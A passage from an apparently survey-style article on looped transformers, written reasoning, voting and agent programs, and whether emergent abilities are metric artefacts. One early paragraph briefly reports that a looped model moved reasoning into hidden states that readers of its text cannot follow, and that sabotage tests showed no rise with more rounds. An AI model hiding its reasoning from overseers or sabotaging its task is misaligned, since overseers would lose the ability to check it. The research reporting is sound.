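By this measure, Ward and colleagues estimate the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about three minutes and find that the horizon of leading models has doubled roughly every 373 days, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. Thinking Machines may have used different tasks, so its 37 seconds can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's three minutes. The ratio between its results for one round and three is more informative, and it shows that tripling the rounds multiplied the horizon by 2.3, about as much as fifteen months of progress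 on that trend.

On a test of serial reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, the variable-loop model kept improving up to ten rounds, twice the number used in its training. Its scores also rose with more rounds on tasks that require finding and connecting information in long texts. More rounds did not help on four tests of factual knowledge, two of them about images. Thinking Machines concludes that knowledge depends mostly on the total number of parameters.

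This is the clearest evidence for the split between reasoning and knowledge, because the same parameters produced all the results. It also shows a trade-off between two kinds of feedback. As the number of rounds increased, the model's written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible. The model did part of its reasoning in hidden states, which someone reading only the text cannot follow. In tests of whether the model would sabotage its task, sabotage did not trend upward with more rounds.

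### Rounds beyond the training range

Trained models usually stop improving at some point as the looped block repeats, and some get worse. If the block carried out a general procedure, a user could run it for as long as a problem required.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that repeats a block of four layers. They varied the number of passes through this block at random during training so that the model would learn to work with different counts. Le and colleagues report its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text. Huginn scored 58.5% with eight passes, 64.7% with sixteen and 65.2% with thirty-two. Going from sixteen passes to thirty-two added half a percentage point and cut the model's speed from 380 to 201 tokens per second.

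Ouro-1.4B, another looped language model, normally runs four rounds. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. The model averaged 64.5% with two rounds and 67.4% with four, but only 55.1% with eight.

The mathematics of repeated functions helps to explain the decline. A hidden state *h** is a fixed point if another round leaves it unchanged, so that *F*(*h**) = *h**. If something pushes the state a small distance δ away from the fixed point, one more round changes that distance to approximately

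δ′ ≈ *J*δ

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. The spectral radius of *J* is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks particular directions. If it is below 1, small disturbances die out. If it is above 1, some of them grow. A disturbance that grows by 10% per round doubles in about seven rounds and is 21 times as large after 32.

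Unlike Hopfield's network, a looped transformer need not settle. Yang and colleagues trained a single transformer layer to add four-digit numbers in four rounds, and found that the outcome depended on where the layer rescaled its hidden state. In some versions, the layer did not rescale the state after adding each round's result to it. These models could run for somewhat more rounds than in training, but the state kept growing and accuracy eventually collapsed. In other versions, the layer rescaled the state after adding each result, which kept the state within bounds, but it settled at a point that gave wrong answers.

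The proposed remedy, STARS, varies the number of rounds during training and penalises a large spectral radius. On the addition task, accuracy was then 100% at every number of rounds tested. On Ouro-1.4B the improvement was partial. With ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the average score fell from 70.5% at four rounds to 53.0% at eight. With STARS it fell from 74.2% to 65.6%. The stabilised model still did worse with extra rounds, so it had not learned a procedure that could continue indefinitely.

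Other results are mixed on whether extra rounds help. Prairie and colleagues (2026) built Parcae, a looped model designed for stability, and found that its loss levels off near the average number of rounds used in training. Schwethelm and colleagues conclude from this and similar reports about Ouro that developers should treat the recurrence count as part of a model's design rather than raise it freely later. Yet Thinking Machines' model improved when run for twice as many rounds as in training. The choice of test may explain the difference. Most tokens in ordinary text probably need few sequential steps, so extra rounds can lower a model's average loss only slightly, whereas a serial reasoning test consists of problems that need many steps.

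Le and colleagues also distinguish between improving with more rounds than a model was trained on and improving within the number it was trained on. Kohli and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer block with eight rounds on problems of up to twelve reasoning steps. With more rounds, it solved some problems that required more steps than any in its training, even though both the problem length and the number of rounds were new to it. If a model has already been trained with 32 rounds, an improvement between 8 and 32 shows only that it uses the rounds it was trained to use.

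### Very small recursive models

Some looped networks are thousands of times smaller than a typical language model and solve only one kind of puzzle. The tiny recursive model (TRM) by Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) repeatedly applies a two-layer network to a current answer and a set of working notes, both stored as numbers. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, compare it with their own design on difficult Sudoku puzzles and mazes, with about a thousand training examples for each task:

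| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27 million | 0% | 0% |
| Attractor Model | 7 million | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor Model | 27 million | 91.4% | 93.1% |

TRM solved most of the puzzles, but a version about four times larger solved none. The designers of a rival model reported these figures, and they had less reason to look for settings that would make the larger TRM work. But their own model improved with size on the same tasks, so the decline isn't a general property of small looped networks. With so few training puzzles, a larger network also has more ways to fit them without learning a method that works on new ones.

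An Attractor Model uses an algorithm to search directly for its loop's fixed point, instead of running the loop for a set number of rounds. Training adjusts the network so that this fixed point gives the right answer. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad suggest that this requirement keeps larger networks from going wrong.

They also built language models on the same principle, in which an ordinary transformer makes a first guess and a looped module refines it. At 770 million parameters, the model performed similarly to an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters trained on twice as many tokens. Its perplexity was slightly worse (12.09 against 11.95), but its average score on a set of standard tests was slightly better (26.8 against 25.5).

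After training, removing the looped module hardly changed the results, because the first guess had moved so close to the fixed point. At all three sizes tested, the model without its loop did at least as well as Parcae with eight rounds. The feedback had improved what the rest of the network learned, and the network kept most of that benefit when it ran without the loop.

An experiment that removes a loop therefore has to specify whether it does so before or after training. Switching off the loop in a trained Attractor Model makes feedback appear to contribute almost nothing, but training the same network without the loop would show what feedback contributed to learning. He and colleagues erased the chain of thought of a model that had learned to rely on it, a test that could overstate how much written reasoning contributes.

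### Is there a threshold?

None of the language-model results shows an ability appearing suddenly at some recurrence count. The formula by Schwethelm and colleagues cannot represent a threshold, because its factor *r*^φ rises smoothly. But a sudden improvement at four or eight rounds would have produced a mismatch between the formula and the models with that count. The average mismatch at each count was at most 0.006, much smaller than the gaps between looped and ordinary models. A jump on a single task might still not be visible in the average loss.

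The variable-loop model had a 16-second horizon with one round, so the next two rounds extended an existing ability. Huginn's score with eight rounds was far above the 25% expected from guessing, and further rounds brought diminishing gains.

One set of scores looks like a threshold, but the pattern could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues tested Recurrent-Llama-3.2, an ordinary model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, on 40 problems from a 2023 mathematics competition. It solved none with two rounds, two (5%) with four and three (7.5%) with eight. A model that solves 5% of such problems on average has a 13% chance of solving none of 40. A second converted model solved none, one and none.

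The puzzle results come closer, since the ordinary transformer with 27 million parameters solved no Sudokus or mazes and the Attractor Model of the same size solved more than 90%. But if a puzzle counts only when every cell is right, a score of zero can hide partial success, as it can with long sums. The two networks also differed in depth, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loop from that of a longer computation. Sesodia and colleagues matched depth in their ring task, where the looped network's clear advantage at one learning rate nearly disappeared at a lower one.

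## Experiments with loops outside the network: written reasoning, tools and agent programs

Loops outside a network are easier to study than loops inside it, which usually require researchers to train two models and compare them. With an outside loop, researchers can keep a trained model's parameters fixed and change only what happens between forward passes, so any gain comes from the loop. Once developers train the model to use the loop, a gain can no longer be attributed to the loop alone, because the parameters have changed too.

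### Prompting for steps

An influential early experiment required no training at all. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of each question. In one version the examples gave only the answers, and in the other they also gave the steps. These are the scores on GSM8K, a test of mathematical word problems:

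| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The small models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues called the benefit an emergent ability that appears at around 100 billion parameters, but PaLM's score already tripled at 62 billion. On an easier task, joining the last letters of two words, even the 8-billion-parameter PaLM improved from 2.6% to over 18%. The size at which the loop starts to help seems to depend on how hard each step is.

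The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with either kind of prompt, but on multi-step problems from the same collection its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Writing more text gives a model more forward passes, which might help regardless of what the text says. One test of this had the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer. It scored 6.4%, about the same as with no written steps. When it wrote its reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The gain from written reasoning therefore seems to come from feeding intermediate results back in, although nobody had trained the model to do anything useful while writing dots.

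### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of runs. If error checking raises accuracy on each step to 99%, the model will complete it in about 82% of runs.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to get the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s*:

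*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

where *p* is the chance of getting one step right. For an even chance of success, *H* is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that *p* stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

A larger network can provide the extra reliability, but so can a loop. In the voting scheme of Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a program asks the same model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. If there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance of choosing the right one is

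*p*′ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 90% and a lead of three votes, *p*′ is 99.86%, at a cost of about 3.7 answers per step on average. Over 20 steps, the two formulas together give:

| Chance of getting one step right | 20 steps without voting | 20 steps with a three-vote lead |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 73% |
| 90% | 12% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

Size and feedback therefore strengthen each other's effects. Voting doesn't help when the model's accuracy on single steps is 50%, and when accuracy is below 50%, voting makes it worse. If larger models' accuracy on single steps rose steadily from 60% to 80% to 90%, the same voting program would go from almost certainly failing the whole task to almost certainly completing it. On a graph of completed tasks, this would look like a sudden new ability, just as steady gains in accuracy per digit can when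 only whole sums are scored.

### When errors feed back

Real errors are not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

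To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made, including the largest models. This is probably because models learn in training to continue a text in the way it has begun, so they continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

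A larger network thus performed better with a long history but not with one that contained errors. Changing the loop helped more. Removing earlier turns from the input reduced the problem, while telling the model to check its own answers did not fully solve it. Qwen3 models that wrote out reasoning at each turn were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason, and their earlier reasoning was also left out of the history, so the experiment does not show which of the two protected them.

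### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, brought this kind of training into wide use. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. DeepSeek-V3 could not add four numbers without written reasoning in a version of the running-total task where the model receives all the words at once. R1, its reasoning version, could add over 100 with at least 80% accuracy, but this comparison changes both the loop and the parameters. Models without this training also improved a good deal when prompted to write out steps, so the training explains only part of the difference.

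Once a reasoning model exists, researchers can again fix its parameters and vary how long it reasons. A common method is budget forcing. If the model tries to finish early, a program adds the word "Wait" to make it continue, and when it reaches its limit the program makes it answer. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, applied this to a 32-billion-parameter version of R1 on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition:

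| Reasoning tokens | 500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 28.2% | 37.8% | 46.5% | 53.8% | 55.8% | 54.9% |

Going from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens added 8.7 percentage points, going from 4,000 to 8,000 added 7.3, and going from 8,000 to 16,000 added 1.1. On another mathematics test, the best length ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest.

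Zhou and colleagues conclude that too much reasoning does harm because models change correct answers to wrong ones. In one case, the model reached the right answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, then changed it to 198 to correct a supposed overcount. But the results support diminishing returns better than they support a decline. Scores fall by less than one problem out of 60 after 12,000 tokens. The researchers also counted 79 switches from right to wrong after that point and only 24 from wrong to right, which would imply a far larger fall than the scores show.

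Other experiments that force a model to keep reasoning have had conflicting results. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) cites a result by Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), who raised a model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57% this way, a gain of about two problems on a 30-problem test. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that smaller models derived from R1 became steadily less accurate as they were forced to extend their reasoning from about 17,000 tokens to 25,000. One suggested explanation is that these models already check their own work, so making them continue leads them to second-guess it. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also reports that accuracy first rises with length, then drops as the output becomes repetitive.

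*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) reports a much larger set of measurements on Qwen3.5-9B, a reasoning model with nine billion parameters. On 1,276 hard problems, the model reached a limit of 32,000 tokens 213 times. When allowed to continue to 80,000 tokens in those cases, it solved 32 more problems. Longer reasoning therefore helped, but much of it was unnecessary. Lorup made the model give a provisional answer every 2,048 tokens and found that 54% of its reasoning on these problems came after the answer had stopped changing. Cutting that part is hard because nobody knows in advance whether an answer will change again. Stopping as soon as three provisional answers in a row agreed lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the set of problems.

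Lorup then changed the model's parameters by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. The new model used a third fewer tokens on 8,983 problems, and its score fell from 82.2% to 82.0%. But with the limit raised to 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer of the hard problems, mostly in competition mathematics. The number of passes through the loop is therefore a poor measure of what the loop contributes, because training can remove many passes with little loss of accuracy except on the longest problems.

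### Retries, tools and a million moves

The simplest outer program runs the model on the same question several times and takes the most common answer. For Qwen3.5-9B on a set of 498 problems, Lorup found that this raised accuracy from 86.5% with one attempt to 88.3% with four, using four times the tokens. At least one of the four attempts was right on 91.9% of the problems, so a program that could identify correct answers would gain three times as much accuracy from them as voting does.

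A tool can take over a step that a network does poorly. Wei and colleagues had a program recalculate every equation in the models' written steps and carry the corrected results forward. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easy word problems, this raised the accuracy of UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model, from 19.1% to 42.7%. The largest PaLM model, which made few arithmetic errors there, went from 93.3% to 93.5%. On the harder GSM8K problems, UL2 reached only 6.9% even with the calculator, because it rarely set up the right equations. The models never saw the corrected results, so the experiment tested a tool without feedback to the network.

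The largest gain comes from the program that Meyerson and colleagues built for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Leading models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle only with up to five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, on 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

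MAKER makes separate calls to the model for every move. Each call contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and the model returns one move and the new position. The program discards answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, then accepts the first answer to lead by three votes. MAKER completed the puzzle without an error. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has effectively no chance of making a million correct moves in a row, but with this voting rule the calculated chance is about 99.9%.

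That calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they were not entirely independent. One move, for example, took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted answers helped mainly because those answers tended to be wrong on the same moves. The task also suits the method unusually well because the researchers could supply both the strategy and the division into steps, and many tasks come with neither.

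### One agent or a team

Some agent programs run several copies of a model, each with its own role, and pass messages between them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. The others had a coordinator, direct discussion between agents, or both. The researchers tested these five designs with nine models on six tasks, for a total of 260 combinations, and gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

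| Task | One agent | Best team | Relative change across the four teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

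On average, teams of agents performed almost the same as single agents (−0.3%). Teams did well in finance because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent crafts an object by looking up the recipe and placing the materials. A team splits this short sequence into separate jobs and uses much of its budget on messages between agents.

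Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to predict performance from the model's general ability, the task and the way the agents work together. It explains 37% of the variation in performance on combinations left out of the fit, and it picks the best design in 87% of those cases. Performance rose in a straight line with the models' general ability, though the models covered only a limited range of ability. The researchers also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This estimate is rough because it depends on a coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On office tasks, one kind of team did better than a single agent even though the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time.

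Some teams of agents can be replaced by a single agent. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, rewrote each agent's role as a "skill", a set of instructions that a single model can select. The team used three calls to break a problem into parts, solve it and check the result, while the single agent, GPT-4o mini, did all three in one call. The score fell from 94% to 92% on mathematical word problems and rose from 84% to 88% on questions that require combining several facts. It stayed at 100% on a programming test, but that test checked only whether the code had valid syntax. The single agent used 54% fewer tokens on average and took half the time.

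The conversion removes the messages between agents but keeps a loop, because the model still reads its own text. Li argues that the conversion works only if the agents can take turns, share all their information and use the same model. It fails for debates between opponents, agents with private information, and independent attempts such as those that voting requires.

A single agent can also have too many skills to choose from reliably. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill over 90% of the time from libraries of up to 20, but only about 20% of the time from 200. The fitted curve falls smoothly and reaches half its maximum accuracy only at 80 to 90 skills, so the decline is at most steep, not the phase transition Li calls it. Similar skills caused many of the errors. The models made no mistakes with 20 clearly distinct skills, but adding one similar skill for each lowered accuracy by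 7% to 30%.

### Where the system ends

Whether GPT-4.1 mini or MAKER solved the 20-disk puzzle depends on what counts as the system. On one view, the system is the network alone. The program changes neither the network's parameters nor the calculation in each forward pass, so on this view it cannot have made the network a different kind of thing. This view has the advantage of not crediting the network with work done elsewhere. In the Hanoi experiment, the researchers supplied the strategy, the program kept track of the position and counted votes, and the model only applied a rule to one position at a time. But a network without any program produces only one set of probabilities for one token, so the view, taken strictly, implies that no language model can write a sentence.

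The other view counts the network and its program as one system. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent this way and note that it can have abilities its bare model lacks. For example, adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed teamwork in the card game Hanabi into reasonable play. They compare the program's stored notes to the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's 1998 argument for the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers argued that a notebook someone reliably consults can play the same role as memory and should count as part of that person's thinking. An agent that keeps a map in a file likewise has a model of its surroundings, which belongs to the whole system and which anyone can open and read.

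If we count external tools as part of the system, it is hard to decide where the system ends. A model that passes every position to a chess program would count as a strong chess player, although the network contributes nothing to the chess. Swapping the parts one at a time helps show what each contributes. Adding a calculator more than doubled UL2's score on easy problems but barely changed PaLM's, so the arithmetic in the improved UL2 system came mostly from the calculator.

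The choice of boundary changes the answer under each meaning of "the same kind of system" when someone adds a program to a trained network:

| Meaning of "the same kind" | Network alone | Network with its program |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Same | Different, because it now has a loop |
| Computable functions | Same for each forward pass | Often more, depending on the number of steps and the tools |
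| Mechanism | Same within each forward pass | Different, because some steps now happen outside the network |
| Scaling law | Same, because its loss on a given text is unchanged | No established law, only rough formulas for particular tasks |

Training reasoning models such as R1 has changed the network's parameters and may also have changed its mechanism. So even if we count only the network as the system, we can no longer assume that it is the same kind of system as it was before that training.

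Widening the system's boundary to include the program does not automatically make a new ability emergent either. GPT-4.1 mini can make a million correct moves with the MAKER program but not without it. However, before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the model's error rate on a sample of single moves and calculated that requiring a three-vote lead for each move would give at least a 95% chance of success. The ability is therefore not emergent under a definition that requires unpredictability.

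## How abilities change across models of different sizes

Meyerson and colleagues could forecast MAKER's success because they had measured the error rate on single moves, which is a finer measurement than whether the puzzle was finished. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and researchers disagree about whether finer measurements would also have made those abilities predictable.

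### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

By 2022, scaling laws could forecast a large model's loss quite accurately, but Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that particular abilities were much harder to forecast. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The model with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was correct 80% of the time. On MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%. The version with 280 billion scored 60%.

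Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting a model's performance to forecasting the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Loss is also an average, so it can fall smoothly while performance on one task changes quickly.

How sudden the addition result looks depends on the assumed trend. A straight line through the results at 6 and 13 billion parameters rises by about 21 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 8% to 80% would take about 3.5 tenfold increases, but it took little more than one. An exponential curve through the same two results, however, would have passed 80% long before 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the curve's shape between them is unknown.

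Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gathered many more such cases from published work. They plotted test scores against training compute for five families of models: GPT-3, Gopher, DeepMind's Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In the main comparison, each model saw a few worked examples in its prompt and received no further training for the task. On eight tests, the curves ran flat near the level of guessing and then rose well above it. Wei and colleagues also counted techniques, such as writing out steps, that help only models above a certain size. These are some of their cases:

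| Ability | Family | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers better with written steps, after extra training | LaMDA | 40 million |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Unscrambling words | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
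| Judging a word's meaning in context (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

These sizes differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so networks don't start to gain new abilities at one common size. The size can also differ between model families on the same task. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models rose above guessing at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA models only at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues accepted that smaller models could gain an ability through better data or training. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, roughly matched the largest GPT-3 on a set of language-understanding tests.

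"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, by extrapolating from the smaller models. It also concluded that further scaling would probably produce more of them. Its best example is Word in Context (WiC), a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective was the cause. PaLM later succeeded without a major change of design, using about eight times the training compute of the largest GPT-3. This shows that chance-level results in smaller models are poor evidence that an ability will never appear. However, PaLM also had different training data, so scale may not be the only reason it succeeded.

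### The metric argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their derivation starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss per token falls with the number of parameters *N* as

*L*(*N*) = (*c*/*N*)ᵅ

where *c* and α are positive constants. The probability that the model gives to the correct token is then

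*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*c*/*N*)ᵅ)

and it rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that an answer has *K* tokens and earns a point only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, the expected score is

accuracy = *p*(*N*)ᴷ

A researcher could instead count the wrong tokens, which number about *K*(1 − *p*(*N*)) on average. This count changes in proportion to *p*, while the exact-match score depends on its *K*th power. For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures compare as follows:

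| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens, on average | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three errors but adds only 11 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 80% to 95% removes half as many errors but adds 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably score zero.

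Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way, because a model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this with an underlying score *z* that grows steadily with scale *s*:

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*

If the model passes whenever *z* exceeds a threshold, its result on that question changes from wrong to right at one particular scale, even though *z* changes smoothly. This explains a jump on a single question better than a jump on a whole test. If the questions vary in difficulty, models will cross the thresholds at different sizes, and the average score will rise gradually. The average jumps only if many questions have thresholds close together.

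### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, the share that was exactly correct stayed near zero for the smaller models and then rose sharply with size. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this measure, performance improved steadily with size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model gave exactly correct answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula implies.

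The formula is an approximation because a model's errors on successive tokens are not independent, as the researchers acknowledge. The test also included no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so its four data points can show that the small models were already improving but cannot rule out a bend in the curve within that gap.

Next, the researchers surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that Wei and colleagues had drawn on. They reasoned that if abilities really appear suddenly, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric. They found possible jumps under at most 5 of the collection's 39 preferred metrics. Two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand. LaMDA models showed jumps in multiple-choice grade on some tasks, but these disappeared when the researchers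 switched to a metric based on the models' probabilities.

The two numbers in this survey are weaker evidence than they appear. If most BIG-Bench tasks are graded by exact match or multiple choice, most jumps will occur under those metrics, whatever causes the jumps. The count of 5 metrics out of 39 depends on a formula that divides the total change in score by the size of a typical step. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the debate, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. This is below the cut-off that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used, although most people would call the last step a jump.

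Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo note that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which makes some 88,000 combinations. A search through that many results will turn up some jumps in performance by chance.

The researchers also created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single characters, but seemed to gain a new ability when they earned a point only for classifying several in a row correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models.

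"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" says that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims appear to be mirages. Its lead author, Rylan Schaeffer, went further in public. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, quotes him as saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

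### When only complete success counts

An exact-match score can be the right metric. A password with nine of ten characters correct doesn't work, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make this point about policy in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, since the outcome people care about there may be all or nothing. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences.

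This reply shows that the jumps matter in practice. Someone who needs ten correct tokens in a row will find a model with 80% accuracy per token nearly useless and one with 99% accuracy reliable, even if the network improved steadily in between. But the reply doesn't support the claim that the network changed in kind, because the same steady improvement explains both scores. The change is also predictable, since anyone who measures accuracy per token can calculate roughly when whole answers will start to come out right.

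### Bends on smooth metrics

A stronger reply is that some jumps remain when the metric is smooth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), questions about the periodic table, and two translation tasks as examples. Snell and colleagues still found a threshold on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when they measured the probability of the correct answer. Wei and colleagues had also noted that several of their cases were classification tasks, which don't require a long string of correct tokens.

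These cases show that exact-match scoring can't explain every jump, but still finer measurements might show progress in the small models. For six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even in models whose test scores were flat. They noted that this didn't explain why the scores rose so suddenly or make it possible to predict the model size at which they would. Both points are fair, but the result means that something may be changing inside the models even when their scores are flat on several metrics.

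*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most systematic evidence of thresholds. The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested the models on twelve sets of questions. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, models of all three sizes scored no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved.

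Changing the metric did not remove the threshold. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval, by the probability of the correct answer and by the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. It had been falling even before the threshold, which looks like progress because lower is better. But a model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of

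0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

and the models did no better than this until their loss reached the threshold. They had been learning to spread their bets evenly, and not which answers were right.

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, the results for different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on more text therefore performs like a larger one trained on less, provided both reach the same loss. This also explains how a threshold in loss can look like a threshold in size. If every model trains on the same amount of text, its loss follows

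*L*(*N*) = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)ᵅ

where *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model gets, and *N*₀ and α are constants. The loss crosses a threshold η when

*N* = *N*₀ · (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α)

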